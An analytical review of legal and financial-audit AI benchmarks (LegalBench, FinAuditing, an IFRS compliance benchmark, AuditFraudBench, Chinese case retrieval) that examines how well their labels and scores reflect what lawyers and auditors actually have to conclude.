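| Checking compliance | Classification 9, reasoning 5 |
| Analysing documents such as contracts | Classification 12, information extraction 9, summarising 5 |
| Explaining judgments | Classification 7, reasoning 6, text generation 5 |
| Answering legal questions | Long written answers 23; classification, reasoning and retrieval 9 each |
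| Drafting | Text generation 6, summarising 5 |

Studies of judgment prediction left out the most writing, since 95.8% of them used classification. The compliance studies used yes-or-no answers and came mainly from auditing. Berger and colleagues' study of financial audits was unusual in also allowing "unclear" and "not applicable". Studies of question answering and drafting kept more of the writing.

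A model can give a correct label for a bad reason. Kelsall and colleagues describe a study of hate-speech rules in which models labelled posts well, but performed worse and invented more material when asked to explain a "yes". The researchers thought their simple prompt might be the cause. The scoring of labels can also mislead, because language models write free text and most studies used fixed rules to extract a label from it. In one test of legal question answering, the same answers had a precision of 35% when only exact matches counted and 81.2% when near matches also counted.

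Kelsall and colleagues argue that popular measures such as F1 and accuracy help turn legal work into labelling, because researchers need labels to report them. This is plausible, but a count of published designs cannot establish it. A literature review also cannot show whether results on the labelling tasks mispredict performance on real work. That would take a study of the kind Reynolds calls composition, which tests several systems on both the labels and the full job. The answer may depend on the user. A client deciding whether to settle might need little more than a reliable forecast of who will win, whereas a judge has to give reasons.

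The review contains some evidence that real use differs from the tests. In a study by Hagan, members of the public unfamiliar with chatbots typed queries such as "Tenant rights" and "Evicted by landlord" into Google's Bard and got poor answers. A researcher's carefully worded prompt would not have revealed this. But most of the 140 papers describe prototypes, so they provide little evidence of how deployed products perform.

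### The case for small, checkable tasks

Benchmark builders have good reasons to simplify legal work. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks, assembled from 36 sources with the help of lawyers and legal scholars. Of these, 112 have two possible answers, 35 are multiple-choice, 8 use several labels and only 7 ask for open-ended text.

One reason is that legal annotation is expensive. Older systems needed large sets of labelled examples for training, but newer models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, so the team could spend its effort on more tasks. It also reused existing data. For instance, it turned CUAD, a collection of long contracts in which lawyers had marked important clauses, into 38 yes-or-no tasks. One task is to decide whether a clause gives a party the right to audit the other's books.

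Small tasks are also easy to repeat years later, because each comes with a standard prompt, documentation and a scoring method. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, still includes LegalBench, describes its format as "primarily classification" and follows the official scoring.

LegalBench includes only questions with an objectively correct answer. On other questions, experienced lawyers can disagree widely. In a study that Kelsall and colleagues cite, experienced lawyers looked for conflicts between contract clauses and identified 43, but only two of the participants produced similar annotations. If a benchmark had used any one lawyer's list as the answer key, a system could have lost marks for agreeing with another lawyer.

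Finally, small tasks make errors easier to trace. American law students learn to analyse a problem in four steps: find the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues illustrate this with a company that sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. A court needs to know the company's principal place of business. Under a Supreme Court decision, that is where the senior officers direct the company. They work at the headquarters, so the answer is California. If a system wrote a memo saying Texas, a reader might not know whether it had failed to recall the rule or misapplied it. LegalBench's conclusion tasks supply the rule, so a wrong answer suggests that the system misapplied it.

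Together, these reasons strongly support auditable proxies. With such a proxy, an outsider can dispute a particular label and find the kind of question a system fails on. A law firm that asks a partner whether a system's memos are any good gets a judgement about real work, but others can check that judgement only by reading the memos too.

The drawback is that separate scores do not show how well a system combines the steps. Suppose a system gets each of the four steps right on 95% of problems. It completes all four on 95% of problems if its errors always fall on the same ones, but on only 80% if the errors never overlap. Both figures assume that a step is no harder when the system has to build on its own earlier answer. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and note that lawyers and law students have to apply all the steps to one set of facts.

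They also show that an answer can be correct but leave out the reasoning. In one example, Alice sells Bob her bike, and the model has to say whether the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, governs the contract. An answer that repeats the rule and says "yes" contains no error, but it omits the one necessary inference, that a bike is a good. For some tasks the team therefore graded explanations separately for correctness and for analysis.

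Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) observe in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that the tasks hardest to evaluate also tend to be those where AI would change the profession most. Lawyers can agree on which area of law a text concerns, but there is no single correct way to write a court filing. A benchmark limited to tasks with agreed answers will therefore leave out much of the work that clients pay most for.

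Despite these objections, Kelsall and colleagues accept, as Reynolds does, that benchmarks can help to filter out weak systems before more expensive testing. A system that cannot recognise an audit clause is unlikely to review a contract well, though one that recognises the clause may still review the contract poorly.

### Who builds the test, and who can see it

Someone has to choose a benchmark's tasks and pay for the answers. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine how this affects what the public can learn from a score. They identify six choices: the task, the test items, the procedure, the measurements, the systems included and how much to publish.

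Two commercial examples show why publishing benchmarks matters. An academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool hallucinated on 33% of its queries. The company replied that its internal tests gave an error rate of about 10%. The gap may only reflect a difference in how hard the questions were, but the company did not release enough for anyone to check. Another vendor, Paxton AI, announced accuracy above 94% on what it called a Stanford hallucination benchmark. Guha, Zhang and colleagues could identify the dataset, where the task is to decide whether one case explicitly overruled another, and they point out that even programs that only look at which words appear score almost perfectly on it. Paxton's claim was misleading, but outsiders could discover that because they could inspect the dataset.

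Yet publishing the answer key also damages the test, because developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. An organisation that releases its items may have to write new ones for the next round. Keeping the items private protects the test but requires everyone to trust whoever runs it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has evaluated face recognition since 1994, uses private data. A compromise is to publish some items and withhold the rest, so that outsiders can inspect the kind of question without seeing all the answers.

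None of the obvious candidates is well placed to run such tests alone. Vendors have money and expertise, but they gain from choosing tasks that make their products look good. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but a firm that finds a good one has little reason to tell its competitors. Academics can design a rigorous procedure, but they often lack access to commercial systems and confidential legal work, and journals reward new benchmarks more than repeats of old ones. Public bodies have a mandate to cover the whole market but usually lack technical staff.

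The right answer to a question about eviction can differ between counties and change when a legislature amends a statute, so a thorough legal benchmark might need new answers for every county every year. Medical benchmarks largely avoid this problem, because whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on where the patient lives.

Guha, Zhang and colleagues propose different arrangements for different budgets. With ample money, an independent body could run regular tests, as NIST does for face recognition. With less, a consortium could let public bodies choose the tasks, academics design the tests, and law firms supply funding and graders, though the firms would probably steer the consortium towards their own kind of work. With very little, funders should concentrate on tools for people who cannot afford a lawyer, since those users are least able to judge an answer. The researchers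 base these proposals on an argument about incentives and do not test whether any of the arrangements would produce more valid scores.

The need for public information is still growing. The paper mentions more than 120 documented court cases with AI-invented citations or law. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), published alongside it in July, co-author Daniel Ho puts the number of cases with invented facts, decisions or laws at over 1,700. Such counts show that lawyers and litigants rely on bad output, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how often people use these tools.

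### Saying less, or showing more

Authors who recognise that their tasks do not fully represent the job can make a smaller claim. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) tests only whether a search system can follow explicit cross-references in Danish and Polish legal texts. It criticises earlier benchmarks that claimed to test whether a system uses the context around a passage, because they mostly reused questions from other datasets without showing that the questions needed any context.

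In the paper's example, the question is who gets their costs back if a police officer fails to complete training through the officer's own fault. The passage that gives the answer, the police, refers only to "the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)", so a search system has to connect it with that paragraph to recognise that it answers the question. To build the test, a program finds such references and a language model writes questions about them. The questions then go through two filters, one of which uses a search system that is given no context to remove questions that don't need it.

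When the pair checked a random sample by hand, about 80% of the questions needed the context and pointed to the right passage. The best systems placed the right passage in the top ten for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones, though some of the apparent failures may be due to the roughly one in five questions that were faulty. A claim about performance on these questions is better supported than one about "legal retrieval", because readers know what the questions are meant to require and how often they fall short. But a lawyer can learn almost nothing from it about whether a system finds controlling precedent. The study of Chinese case retrieval instead tests statistically what its relevance labels reflect.

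A different response is to describe precisely what the system receives, what it has to produce and what the scorer checks. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose a one-page record with four fields:

- Represented activity: the kind of work the task stands for. Compiling a table of figures may complete an analysis or serve as a check during an audit.
- Tested setting: the materials, tools and role the system gets, and the point in the job at which it starts.
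- Required work product: what the next person or program needs from it, including sources where someone will have to check them.
- Evaluated result: the part of that product that affects the score.

The last two fields often differ. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, the system has to write a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests check, for example, whether the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list. Hua and colleagues altered the script in three ways that corrupted the data. All three versions passed the six tests, but one additional check caught them. They found that in 13 of the benchmark's 25 public tasks of this type, a system could change established data and still pass every test.

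Hua and colleagues distinguish an evaluation gap from a scope boundary. There is a gap when the scorer ignores something that the task's instructions or the benchmark's claims require, and the builder should then add a check or claim less. A requirement that comes only from the wider job is outside the benchmark's scope, and the score can still support the narrower claim. For example, a compliance test scored on yes-or-no answers has a gap if its builder says it tests "audit-ready findings" but it doesn't check the supporting evidence. If the builder claims only that it tests labels, the evidence is out of scope, and an audit firm has to test for it elsewhere. The record shows the omission but doesn't measure how much it matters to the firm.

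Authors can also argue that their tasks cover the ability they name. LegalBench groups its tasks by type of legal reasoning, so readers can check its coverage by counting the tasks in each category. Of the 162 tasks, 118 test the interpretation of texts and only 5 test the recall of rules. Two contract collections, CUAD and MAUD (a set of merger agreements), supply 72 of the tasks. In a simple average over all tasks, a ten-point improvement on those 72 would raise the average by 4.4 points, while the same improvement on the rule-recall tasks would raise it by 0.3. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks overrepresent contracts and American law. Separate scores for each category would largely remove the distortion, but they would not cover the kinds of work the benchmark leaves out. Even a narrow claim needs an argument about coverage, and Jalocha and Michelsen list better coverage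 of their chosen task as future work.

### When a flag is only a request for review

Some authors use a system's output to choose what people should check, but do not accept it as a finding until a person has judged it. The fullest example is *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026). Germany's statutory health insurers publish more pages of advice on illness, treatment and benefits than their medical and legal specialists can keep checking. Möller's system processed 56,198 pages from 84 websites and sub-sites to prioritize passages for human review.

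Fixed rules screened the pages, and a cheaper language model then sorted them. The model marked 37,983 pages as lower priority, and 18,215 went through a deeper automated review. The system kept signs of possible AI writing separate from signs of possible errors, because knowing that AI helped write a page isn't enough to tell whether the page is accurate. It stored 35,998 passages for possible review and queued 21,452 of them for individual examination.

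Möller states what each result does and does not support. The main limits are these:

| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| 21,452 passages in the review queue | An estimate of the work waiting for specialists | A count of errors or legal violations |
| 31,347 quotations located in the page text | The words were on the page | The words were true |
| Further signals on 100 of 300 lower-priority pages | One model found more to examine in this sample | The share of problems missed across all pages |
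| Two models agreed on 75.8% of 182 cases | The models were moderately consistent | Either model was right |

The 300 pages came from a sample weighted towards risk, so the share of all lower-priority pages that contain a problem may not be a third. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because kappa was only 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.65) and two models can make the same mistake about German benefits law.

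Before anyone publishes a claim about a page or an insurer, Möller requires a located quotation with its context, a check against official sources where they apply, a review of counterarguments and a documented human decision. This rule prevents unchecked model flags from becoming public accusations. It does not measure how good the flags are, and Möller gives no figure for how many of the 21,452 passages contain a real problem.

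The safeguard also needs people with time to apply it. At ten minutes a passage, the queue would take about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of one specialist's work. A smaller study could show whether reviewing the queue is worth that effort. Specialists would judge 300 random passages from the queue and 300 random lower-priority pages, without knowing which were which. This would take about 100 hours at the same pace, and they could then estimate how often the system raises a false alarm and how often it misses a problem.

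## Audit benchmarks compared with what an auditor must conclude

An audit of a company's accounts produces a signed opinion, which investors and lenders use to decide how far to trust the figures. The output for an audit benchmark item is instead a label, a list or a number. Professional standards set out what an auditor needs before signing, so comparing each benchmark with them can show how much of the job it covers.

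### What an auditor needs before signing

Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). Under IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the applicable accounting rules in all material respects. In the United States, the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, sets the standards for auditing private companies and describes its evidence standard as substantially the same as the international one. The PCAOB sets the standards for auditing listed companies and uses the same basic concepts. Public-sector auditors have very similar duties, according to IDI's *Tool 12.b Monitoring Tool FA* (2025), a checklist for monitoring government audits.

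The auditor must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. This is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A misstatement can be a wrong amount, a wrong classification or a missing disclosure.

To reach reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces audit risk to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially misstated. Textbooks often write it as a product:

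Audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

The first factor is the risk that the accounts were materially wrong before the audit, and the second, detection risk, is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss the problem. If an auditor puts the first at 40% for the money customers owe, and will accept an audit risk of 5%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 12.5%. The procedures together must then catch at least 87.5% of material misstatements in that balance. Auditors more often work with words such as "high" and "low" than with percentages, but the reasoning is the same. A tool's recall on a benchmark is also a share of errors caught, but it could stand in for the 87.5% only if the benchmark's errors were material and resembled the errors this company might make.

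The auditor's evidence must be sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500*, the Irish version of the international evidence standard, makes the auditor responsible for designing the procedures that produce this evidence. Under ISA 200, the company's managers must accept that the auditor may request more information and speak to anyone in the company who might hold evidence. A benchmark with a fixed set of documents does not allow the model being tested to do either.

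The IAASB, the international board that writes the ISAs, has proposed changes to its rules on audit evidence and is accepting comments until December 15, 2026 (*Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). Under the proposals, information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it, according to a summary by Australia's standard setter, the AUASB (*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). Running a language model could be part of such a procedure. But if a model labels a passage "complied" and nobody has evaluated whether the passage and the label are reliable, the auditor has only information, not audit evidence.

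Auditors must also exercise professional scepticism, which ISA 200 defines as a questioning mind, alertness to signs of possible misstatement and a critical assessment of the evidence. The proposed revisions add that auditors must not favour evidence that supports the company's figures or exclude evidence that contradicts them. If two customers confirm their debts in letters with the same unusual spelling mistake, a sceptical auditor would telephone both. A test that shows a system one document and collects one label gives it no chance to detect the shared mistake and follow it up.

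Finally, the auditor signs an opinion. If the evidence is too weak for reasonable assurance, the auditor may have to qualify the opinion, decline to give one or withdraw from the audit. According to a textbook chapter from O'Reilly, auditors say they "express an opinion" rather than "certify" the accounts as completely accurate, because they cannot test every item and the company's staff may not be honest. An audit opinion is still a certification in the broader sense of a warranted assurance.

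### Three benchmarks side by side

*FinAuditing* (Wang and colleagues) covers errors in the machine-readable tags of American company filings. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether passages in company accounts satisfy the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules that listed companies follow in many countries. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses items based on cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took action over false or misleading accounts.

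| | *FinAuditing* | IFRS benchmark | *AuditFraudBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 330 retrieval, 440 classification, 332 calculation | 19,998 | 34, 294 and 295 in three tasks |
| Input | Part of a tagged filing and the official list of tags | One passage from the accounts and one paragraph of the rules | Figures with management's explanation; a passage from a filing; a description of misconduct |
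| Required output | Wrong tags; a type of error; a reported and a recalculated number | "Complied", "not complied" or "not applicable" | A label and an explanation |
| Answer key | Messages from an automated rule checker | Three language models where they agreed, people where they did not | SEC enforcement documents and corrected accounts |
| Main metrics | Hit rate, recall, F1 and accuracy | Accuracy and weighted F1 | Accuracy, F1 and word overlap with a reference explanation |
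| Part of an audit | Checking that tags and totals are consistent | Part of one line on a disclosure checklist | Recognising a fraud that is already known |

Hit rate at 20 is the share of items with at least one correct answer among the first 20. Weighted F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how often each label occurs, so common labels count most.

### Errors that a program had already found

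*FinAuditing*'s answer key is based on automated rules from the Data Quality Committee. Wang and colleagues collected 4,545 of the committee's error messages about 372 companies and kept the nine most frequent types, which account for 60% of the messages. They gave the model only the part of the filing that contained the statement in question, which narrows down where the error is.

The rules produce precise answers, and people checked half of the items. But a wrong tag does not always mean a wrong figure. In one example, a filing used the tag for cash and cash equivalents where the rules allowed only the tag for cash. The amount in the accounts may be correct, but anyone who downloads the data may compare it with amounts that measure something different.

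The published scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o chose the right type of relationship error for 92% of items. In the search for wrong tags, no model had a hit rate at 20 above 12.4%, and the best accuracy on the calculation task was 13.9%. Wang and colleagues report no results for 2026 models, so the low scores are poor evidence about what current systems can do.

Some of the low scores may reflect problems with output format and answer length, which an audit firm could fix in an afternoon, rather than the older models' ability. The model with the best calculation accuracy had a calculation error rate of 9% but a structural error rate of 71%, meaning that it often failed to produce the required output format. Wang and colleagues also capped each answer at 512 tokens, or pieces of words. Models that reason at length before answering could easily have run out of room, which would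 help to explain why one of them, Qwen3-32B, scored zero on both of the other tasks.

### From PwC's checklist to three labels

The format of the IFRS benchmark comes from a practical problem at PwC Germany, an audit firm. Its auditors check a company's report against a long list of requirements and have to find the relevant passages for each one. In 2019, researchers working with the firm introduced a tool that ranked passages for each requirement. A later version used a language model to help pick the top five. Auditors still had to read the passages and decide whether they met the requirement.

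*Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2023) tested whether language models could make that decision too. It used 100 items under IFRS, of which PwC auditors had labelled 82 "no", 17 "yes" and one "unclear". It also used 120 items under German accounting law, of which the auditors had labelled 23 "unclear" and 26 "not applicable".

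PwC's main concern was that a model might clear a passage that did not comply, so the researchers paid most attention to the "no" label. On the IFRS items, the open model Llama-2-70b reached an F1 of 87.5% for "no", which Berger and colleagues describe as outstanding. However, a program that always answered "no" would have had an F1 of about 90%, with 82% precision and 100% recall. No model recognised the "unclear" cases. The researchers were not confident that off-the-shelf models could assess compliance reliably. They could not release the data because it belonged to an ongoing industrial project.

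Akasukpe and colleagues set out to build a public replacement. They paired passages from 329 audited annual reports filed in Canada with paragraphs from 18 standards. They left out the older standards numbered IAS, which cover matters such as inventories and cash flow statements and must also be followed by companies reporting under IFRS. They also changed the question by giving each item a single passage, whereas Berger and colleagues had compared a requirement with several passages at once, much as an auditor does.

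The change alters what the labels mean. Suppose a rule requires a company to disclose the length of its leases and the payments due, and the company gives the length in note 12 and the payments in note 19. The company has complied, but each passage is judged on its own and labelled "not complied". Only 4.4% of all pairs are labelled "complied", even though every report had already been audited. A worse problem for an auditor is that the benchmark cannot include complete omissions. If a company has leases and discloses nothing about them, there is no passage to label.

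The new benchmark also has no "unclear" label. In the German data, auditors were supposed to use that label when they lacked the context to decide, and they used it for 19% of the items. An auditor who lacks context gets it, so a system that can recognise such cases would be useful.

#### Who supplied the answers

Akasukpe and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label every pair. The models agreed on 11,161 pairs, and the researchers kept those labels without a human check. Analysts labelled the other 8,837, mostly with one analyst per pair, and two senior specialists settled difficult cases. On 161 pairs that all three analysts labelled, any two of them agreed 65.8% of the time on average, with a modest kappa of 0.39. These pairs were probably harder than most, because the models had disagreed on them.

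This arrangement makes scores on the full benchmark hard to interpret. On the disputed pairs, Gemini was the most accurate of the three models, at 73.7%. Adding the unanimous pairs would raise its accuracy to 88%, because it matches the answer key on those pairs by definition, but nobody has checked whether those answers are right. A better model released later would lose marks wherever it corrected a mistake that all three 2025 models had made. Akasukpe and colleagues recognise the problem and treat scores on the unanimous pairs only as agreement with the models.

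Accuracy on the disputed pairs is misleading for a different reason. Humans labelled 73.9% of them "not applicable", so a program that always gave that answer would be slightly more accurate than Gemini. Weighted F1 separates the two better, at 0.63 for the program and 0.71 for Gemini. The researchers' own classifier, which combines the three models' answers with the content of each pair, reached an accuracy of 82.4% and a weighted F1 of 0.82. CROWDLAB, another way of combining the answers, had an accuracy of 79.1% but would have been almost useless to an auditor looking for breaches, because its F1 for "not complied" was 0.00.

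#### The pairs that never entered the test

The search step may have left out many relevant pairs of passages and rules. For each of 4,000 randomly chosen passages, a search model selected the five paragraphs of the rules that looked most similar, and the benchmark contains only those pairs. When the researchers later used the same model to find relevant passages for a rule, its first 15 results included 20.9% of the passages that people had marked as relevant for one group of rules and 28.3% for another (recall at 15).

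That test ran in the opposite direction from the selection, so it does not give the exact share of relevant pairs missing from the benchmark. Akasukpe and colleagues accept that the loss is probably substantial. With further training, their best search model raised recall on the second group to 45.3%, but an auditor would still have to find more than half of the relevant passages by other means.

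### Fraud that someone had already caught

Consistency checks can miss fraud because fraudulent figures can agree with one another perfectly, as with the invented customer among the receivables. Liu and colleagues start from this weakness. For example, a company may book next year's sales early and tell investors that demand has grown. The revenue figure and the explanation are then both false, even if every total matches its detail.

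The benchmark covers 84 companies. In the first task, a model receives the original and corrected figures and decides whether management's explanation of the results was correct or misleading. In the second, it reads a passage from the original filing and decides whether the passage is misleading. In the third, it reads a description of the misconduct and chooses one of five categories, such as revenue timing or expense deferral.

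The correct answer to every item in the first two tasks is "misleading", so a program that always gave that answer would score 100% on both without reading anything. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the first task but only 4.1% on the second, where it matched the answer key on 12 of 294 passages. The best model on the second task, a Qwen model built for reasoning, matched the key on 72.

The low scores may reflect missing evidence rather than poor reading. In the second task, the models saw only the company's own words, while the people who wrote the answer key also had the enforcement record. An auditor who read only a plausible passage about rising demand might also see no reason to object, which is why auditors check contracts and delivery records. Because the benchmark includes no honest passages, we also can't tell whether the Qwen model was better at detecting fraud or just more likely to call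 any passage fraudulent.

The published results also contain a scoring problem. On the second task, GPT-5.5 and the smaller model Qwen3-8b have the same accuracy, 4.1%, but F1 scores of 0.039 and 0.078. The first F1 score is half the second, as would happen if its average included a label that never occurs in the answer key and the other average left that label out. The F1 scores for different model families are therefore probably not comparable, and accuracy is the safer measure.

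In the third task, the correct answer varies from item to item. GPT-5.5 was right on 52.2% of items, compared with 37.3% for always choosing the most common category. But the input already describes what the company did wrong, using enforcement documents or similar material, so the hard part of the fraud investigation has been done.

Labels drawn from enforcement cases are authoritative because investigators examined evidence that outsiders never see. But a scheme can enter the benchmark only if the SEC found it. Liu and colleagues then filtered the cases for clearly described schemes and ranked them partly by financial impact, which probably favours conspicuous frauds over subtle ones. They could estimate the rate of false alarms by adding filings from companies with no enforcement record, though the estimate would be rough because some of those companies may have committed fraud without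 being caught.

### A $5 million difference

Wang and colleagues introduce *FinAuditing* with the example of a company that reports total cash of $100 million, while the supporting details add up to $95 million. A system that detects the $5 million difference is useful, but the auditor still has to decide whether the difference matters.

Under ISA 200, a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions that people make using the accounts. ISA 320, published in IAASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), leaves this to the auditor's professional judgement about what those people need to know. Auditors often begin with a percentage of some figure in the accounts, but the standard, as reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, calls this only a starting point. A common rule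 of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, which Patron Accounting, an accounting services company, gives as the default for stable, profit-making businesses, within a range of 3% to 10%.

Suppose two companies have the same $5 million difference in cash:

| | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax income | $8 million | $400 million |
| Threshold at 5% | $0.4 million | $20 million |
| Difference compared with threshold | 12.5 times as large | One quarter as large |
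| Benchmark answer | Reported $100 million, recalculated $95 million | Reported $100 million, recalculated $95 million |
| Pre-tax income if the cash is gone | $3 million | $395 million |

The choice of percentage does not change the result of the comparison for these two companies. At 3% to 10% of pre-tax income, the threshold is $0.24 million to $0.8 million for the smaller company and $12 million to $40 million for the larger one. But for a company with pre-tax income of $100 million, the range is $3 million to $10 million, and the result depends on where the auditor sets the threshold.

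The auditor must first find out which number is wrong. *FinAuditing* treats the recalculated figure as the correct one, but the company may have left a bank account out of the supporting details. In that case the $100 million is right, the note is incomplete and profit does not change. If an employee stole the money instead, the smaller company has lost more than half of its pre-tax income, and its auditor would have to insist on a correction or modify the opinion. The larger company's auditor would normally ask for a correction too, but might be able to give a clean opinion without one.

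The $5 million error could be material at the larger company too. If the auditor has already found $16 million of other uncorrected errors that inflate profit, this one brings the total to $21 million, which is over the threshold. The nature of an error also matters. Taxmann's *Know All-about the Concept of Materiality in Audit* lists factors that can make a small misstatement material, including possible fraud, a motive to manage earnings, a pattern of bias in management's estimates, and an effect on executives' pay. If a $5 million error lifts profit just past the target for the chief executive's bonus, the auditor has to treat it more seriously than an error of the same size in a forgotten bank account. The same is true if the company has promised its bank to keep at least $97 million in cash, because the correct balance would breach the loan agreement.

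The benchmark's answer is still right, because the two companies have the same arithmetic problem and should get the same label for it. But it would be a mistake to treat accuracy on that label as accuracy on the auditor's conclusion.

### Which checks are worth automating

A good defence of these benchmarks is that auditors do add up supporting schedules and compare disclosures with checklists. PwC's auditors were already using software to find relevant passages before Berger and colleagues began their study. The work is also slow by hand. At one minute each, a person would need 333 hours to label 20,000 pairs of the kind in the IFRS benchmark, while Akasukpe and colleagues put the cost of running their three models on all of them at about $60. Software can therefore check every disclosure when a person would have time to check only a sample.

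Some evidence suggests that automation helps audits as a whole. Akasukpe and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fedyk and colleagues, which found that audit firms' investment in AI was associated with fewer corrections of published accounts and with lower fees. The study doesn't establish that AI caused these differences, and it predates current language models, so it is better evidence for automation in general than for any tool tested on these benchmarks.

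The defence is weakest where a conventional program already does the job. For the nine types of error in *FinAuditing*, an audit firm can reproduce the answer key by running the published rules. A language model would be useful if it found errors for which nobody has written a rule, but a benchmark whose answers all come from rules cannot show whether it finds them.

A firm also needs to know how often a tool raises a false alarm. Suppose a filing has 1,000 relationships between tags, of which five are wrong. A tool finds all five but also flags 2% of the other 995. The auditor has about 25 flags to check, and only five are real errors. This tool would get a perfect score on a test made up only of errors. Twenty needless checks may still be worth making to find five real errors, but the firm cannot decide that without testing the tool on clean filings.

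Standard setters have so far not changed the auditor's duties. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) proposes guidance on themes including the certification and ongoing monitoring of AI tools. The board published the first of four guides on November 11, 2026, according to ISCA's *International News*. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management* describes the series as helping firms apply existing requirements without adding new ones. A firm that uses a tool with an excellent benchmark score therefore needs the same evidence for its opinion as before.

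The documents in the search test by Fernandes and colleagues come from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which has also tried to automate a longer series of tasks. *INACIA* (Pereira, Assumpcao and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for handling complaints about the misuse of federal money, which are different from audits of company accounts. The system extracts the allegations, examines whether the court should hear the case, assesses whether the claim is plausible and whether delay would cause harm, and then drafts a recommendation.

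Pereira and colleagues estimate that reviewing a case takes about 30 hours of staff time and costs $1,750. INACIA takes less than 20 minutes and initially costs $10. With about 2,000 cases a year, saving 10% of the staff time would free 6,000 hours. But INACIA produces a draft that an auditor must still review before taking responsibility for the recommendation, as auditors do for those they now produce in 30 hours, so the real saving depends on how long a proper review takes. INACIA can run from start to finish without human intervention, although the court could add checkpoints. If it misses an allegation at the first step, the draft may still read well, and the auditor will notice the omission only by going back to the original complaint.

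## Tests of whether legal retrieval scores reflect legal reasoning

A program that always answers "misleading" would get every item right on two of the fraud benchmark's tasks. Legal search benchmarks seldom have such an obvious flaw, but researchers can test them in a similar way, by running a simple rule that uses only part of the information in each item. If the rule does nearly as well as the best system, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence of legal reasoning.

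This is called a partial-input test. It became well known in 2018, when two research teams used it on benchmarks in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They showed that a program could often predict the correct answer from the second sentence alone, although judging whether one sentence implies another requires reading both.

### Ranking Chinese cases by criminal charge

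*Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval* applies the method to three benchmarks of Chinese criminal cases. For a query about a man charged with intentional injury after breaking his neighbour's arm in a quarrel, the researchers' rule ranks every candidate judgment with that charge above every judgment without it. Within each group, it orders the judgments by BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. Whether the neighbour struck first affects the ranking only through words that the query and the judgment share.

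The researchers then calculated how much of the gap between keyword search and the best trained system the rule closes:

Closure = (rule − keyword search) ÷ (best trained system − keyword search)

| NDCG@10 and related figures | LeCaRDv2 | LeCaRDv1 | CAIL2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 160 | 104 | 40 |
| Keyword search | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.764 |
| Charge rule | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.831 |
| Best trained system | 0.877 | 0.845 | 0.851 |
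| Closure | 99.2% | 84.3% | 77.4% |
| Same-charge candidates that are relevant | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Different-charge candidates that are relevant | 22% | 49% | 56% |

On LeCaRDv2, the rule scored within about 0.001 of KELLER, a system trained for Chinese case retrieval. The confidence interval for the closure runs from 87% to 114%, so the study found no reliable difference between the two, though one may still be better. On LeCaRDv1, KELLER was reliably better than the rule. On CAIL2022, the rule scored above KELLER and four other systems but below Qwen3-8B-Reranker, a language model that reorders search results. The CAIL2022 result is the least certain of the three because it is based on only 40 queries and only one system scored above the rule.

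The rule uses the recorded charge, which a real search may not have. When a small classifier predicted the charge instead, the rule still closed 76.6% of the gap on LeCaRDv2, where the classifier was right 92.5% of the time. On LeCaRDv1, where the classifier was right only 36.3% of the time, the rule closed 6.6% of the gap.

#### Why the charge predicts relevance

Most of this link is a deliberate part of LeCaRDv2's design. Its guidelines allow the top relevance grades only when the key elements of the crime match, and those elements largely determine the charge. A judgment about theft can hardly get a top grade for a query about a broken arm. The researchers measure how strongly this grading rule affects the final score and how much the effect varies between benchmarks. They do not present the link as a hidden flaw, since most of it is intended.

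The variation comes mainly from candidates with a different charge. On all three benchmarks, nearly every same-charge candidate is relevant, but so are about half of the different-charge candidates on LeCaRDv1 and CAIL2022. Ranking by charge puts a randomly chosen relevant candidate ahead of a randomly chosen irrelevant one 87% of the time on LeCaRDv2, 76% on LeCaRDv1 and 73% on CAIL2022, counting ties as half. The LeCaRDv2 figure leaves out 47 queries for which every candidate was relevant.

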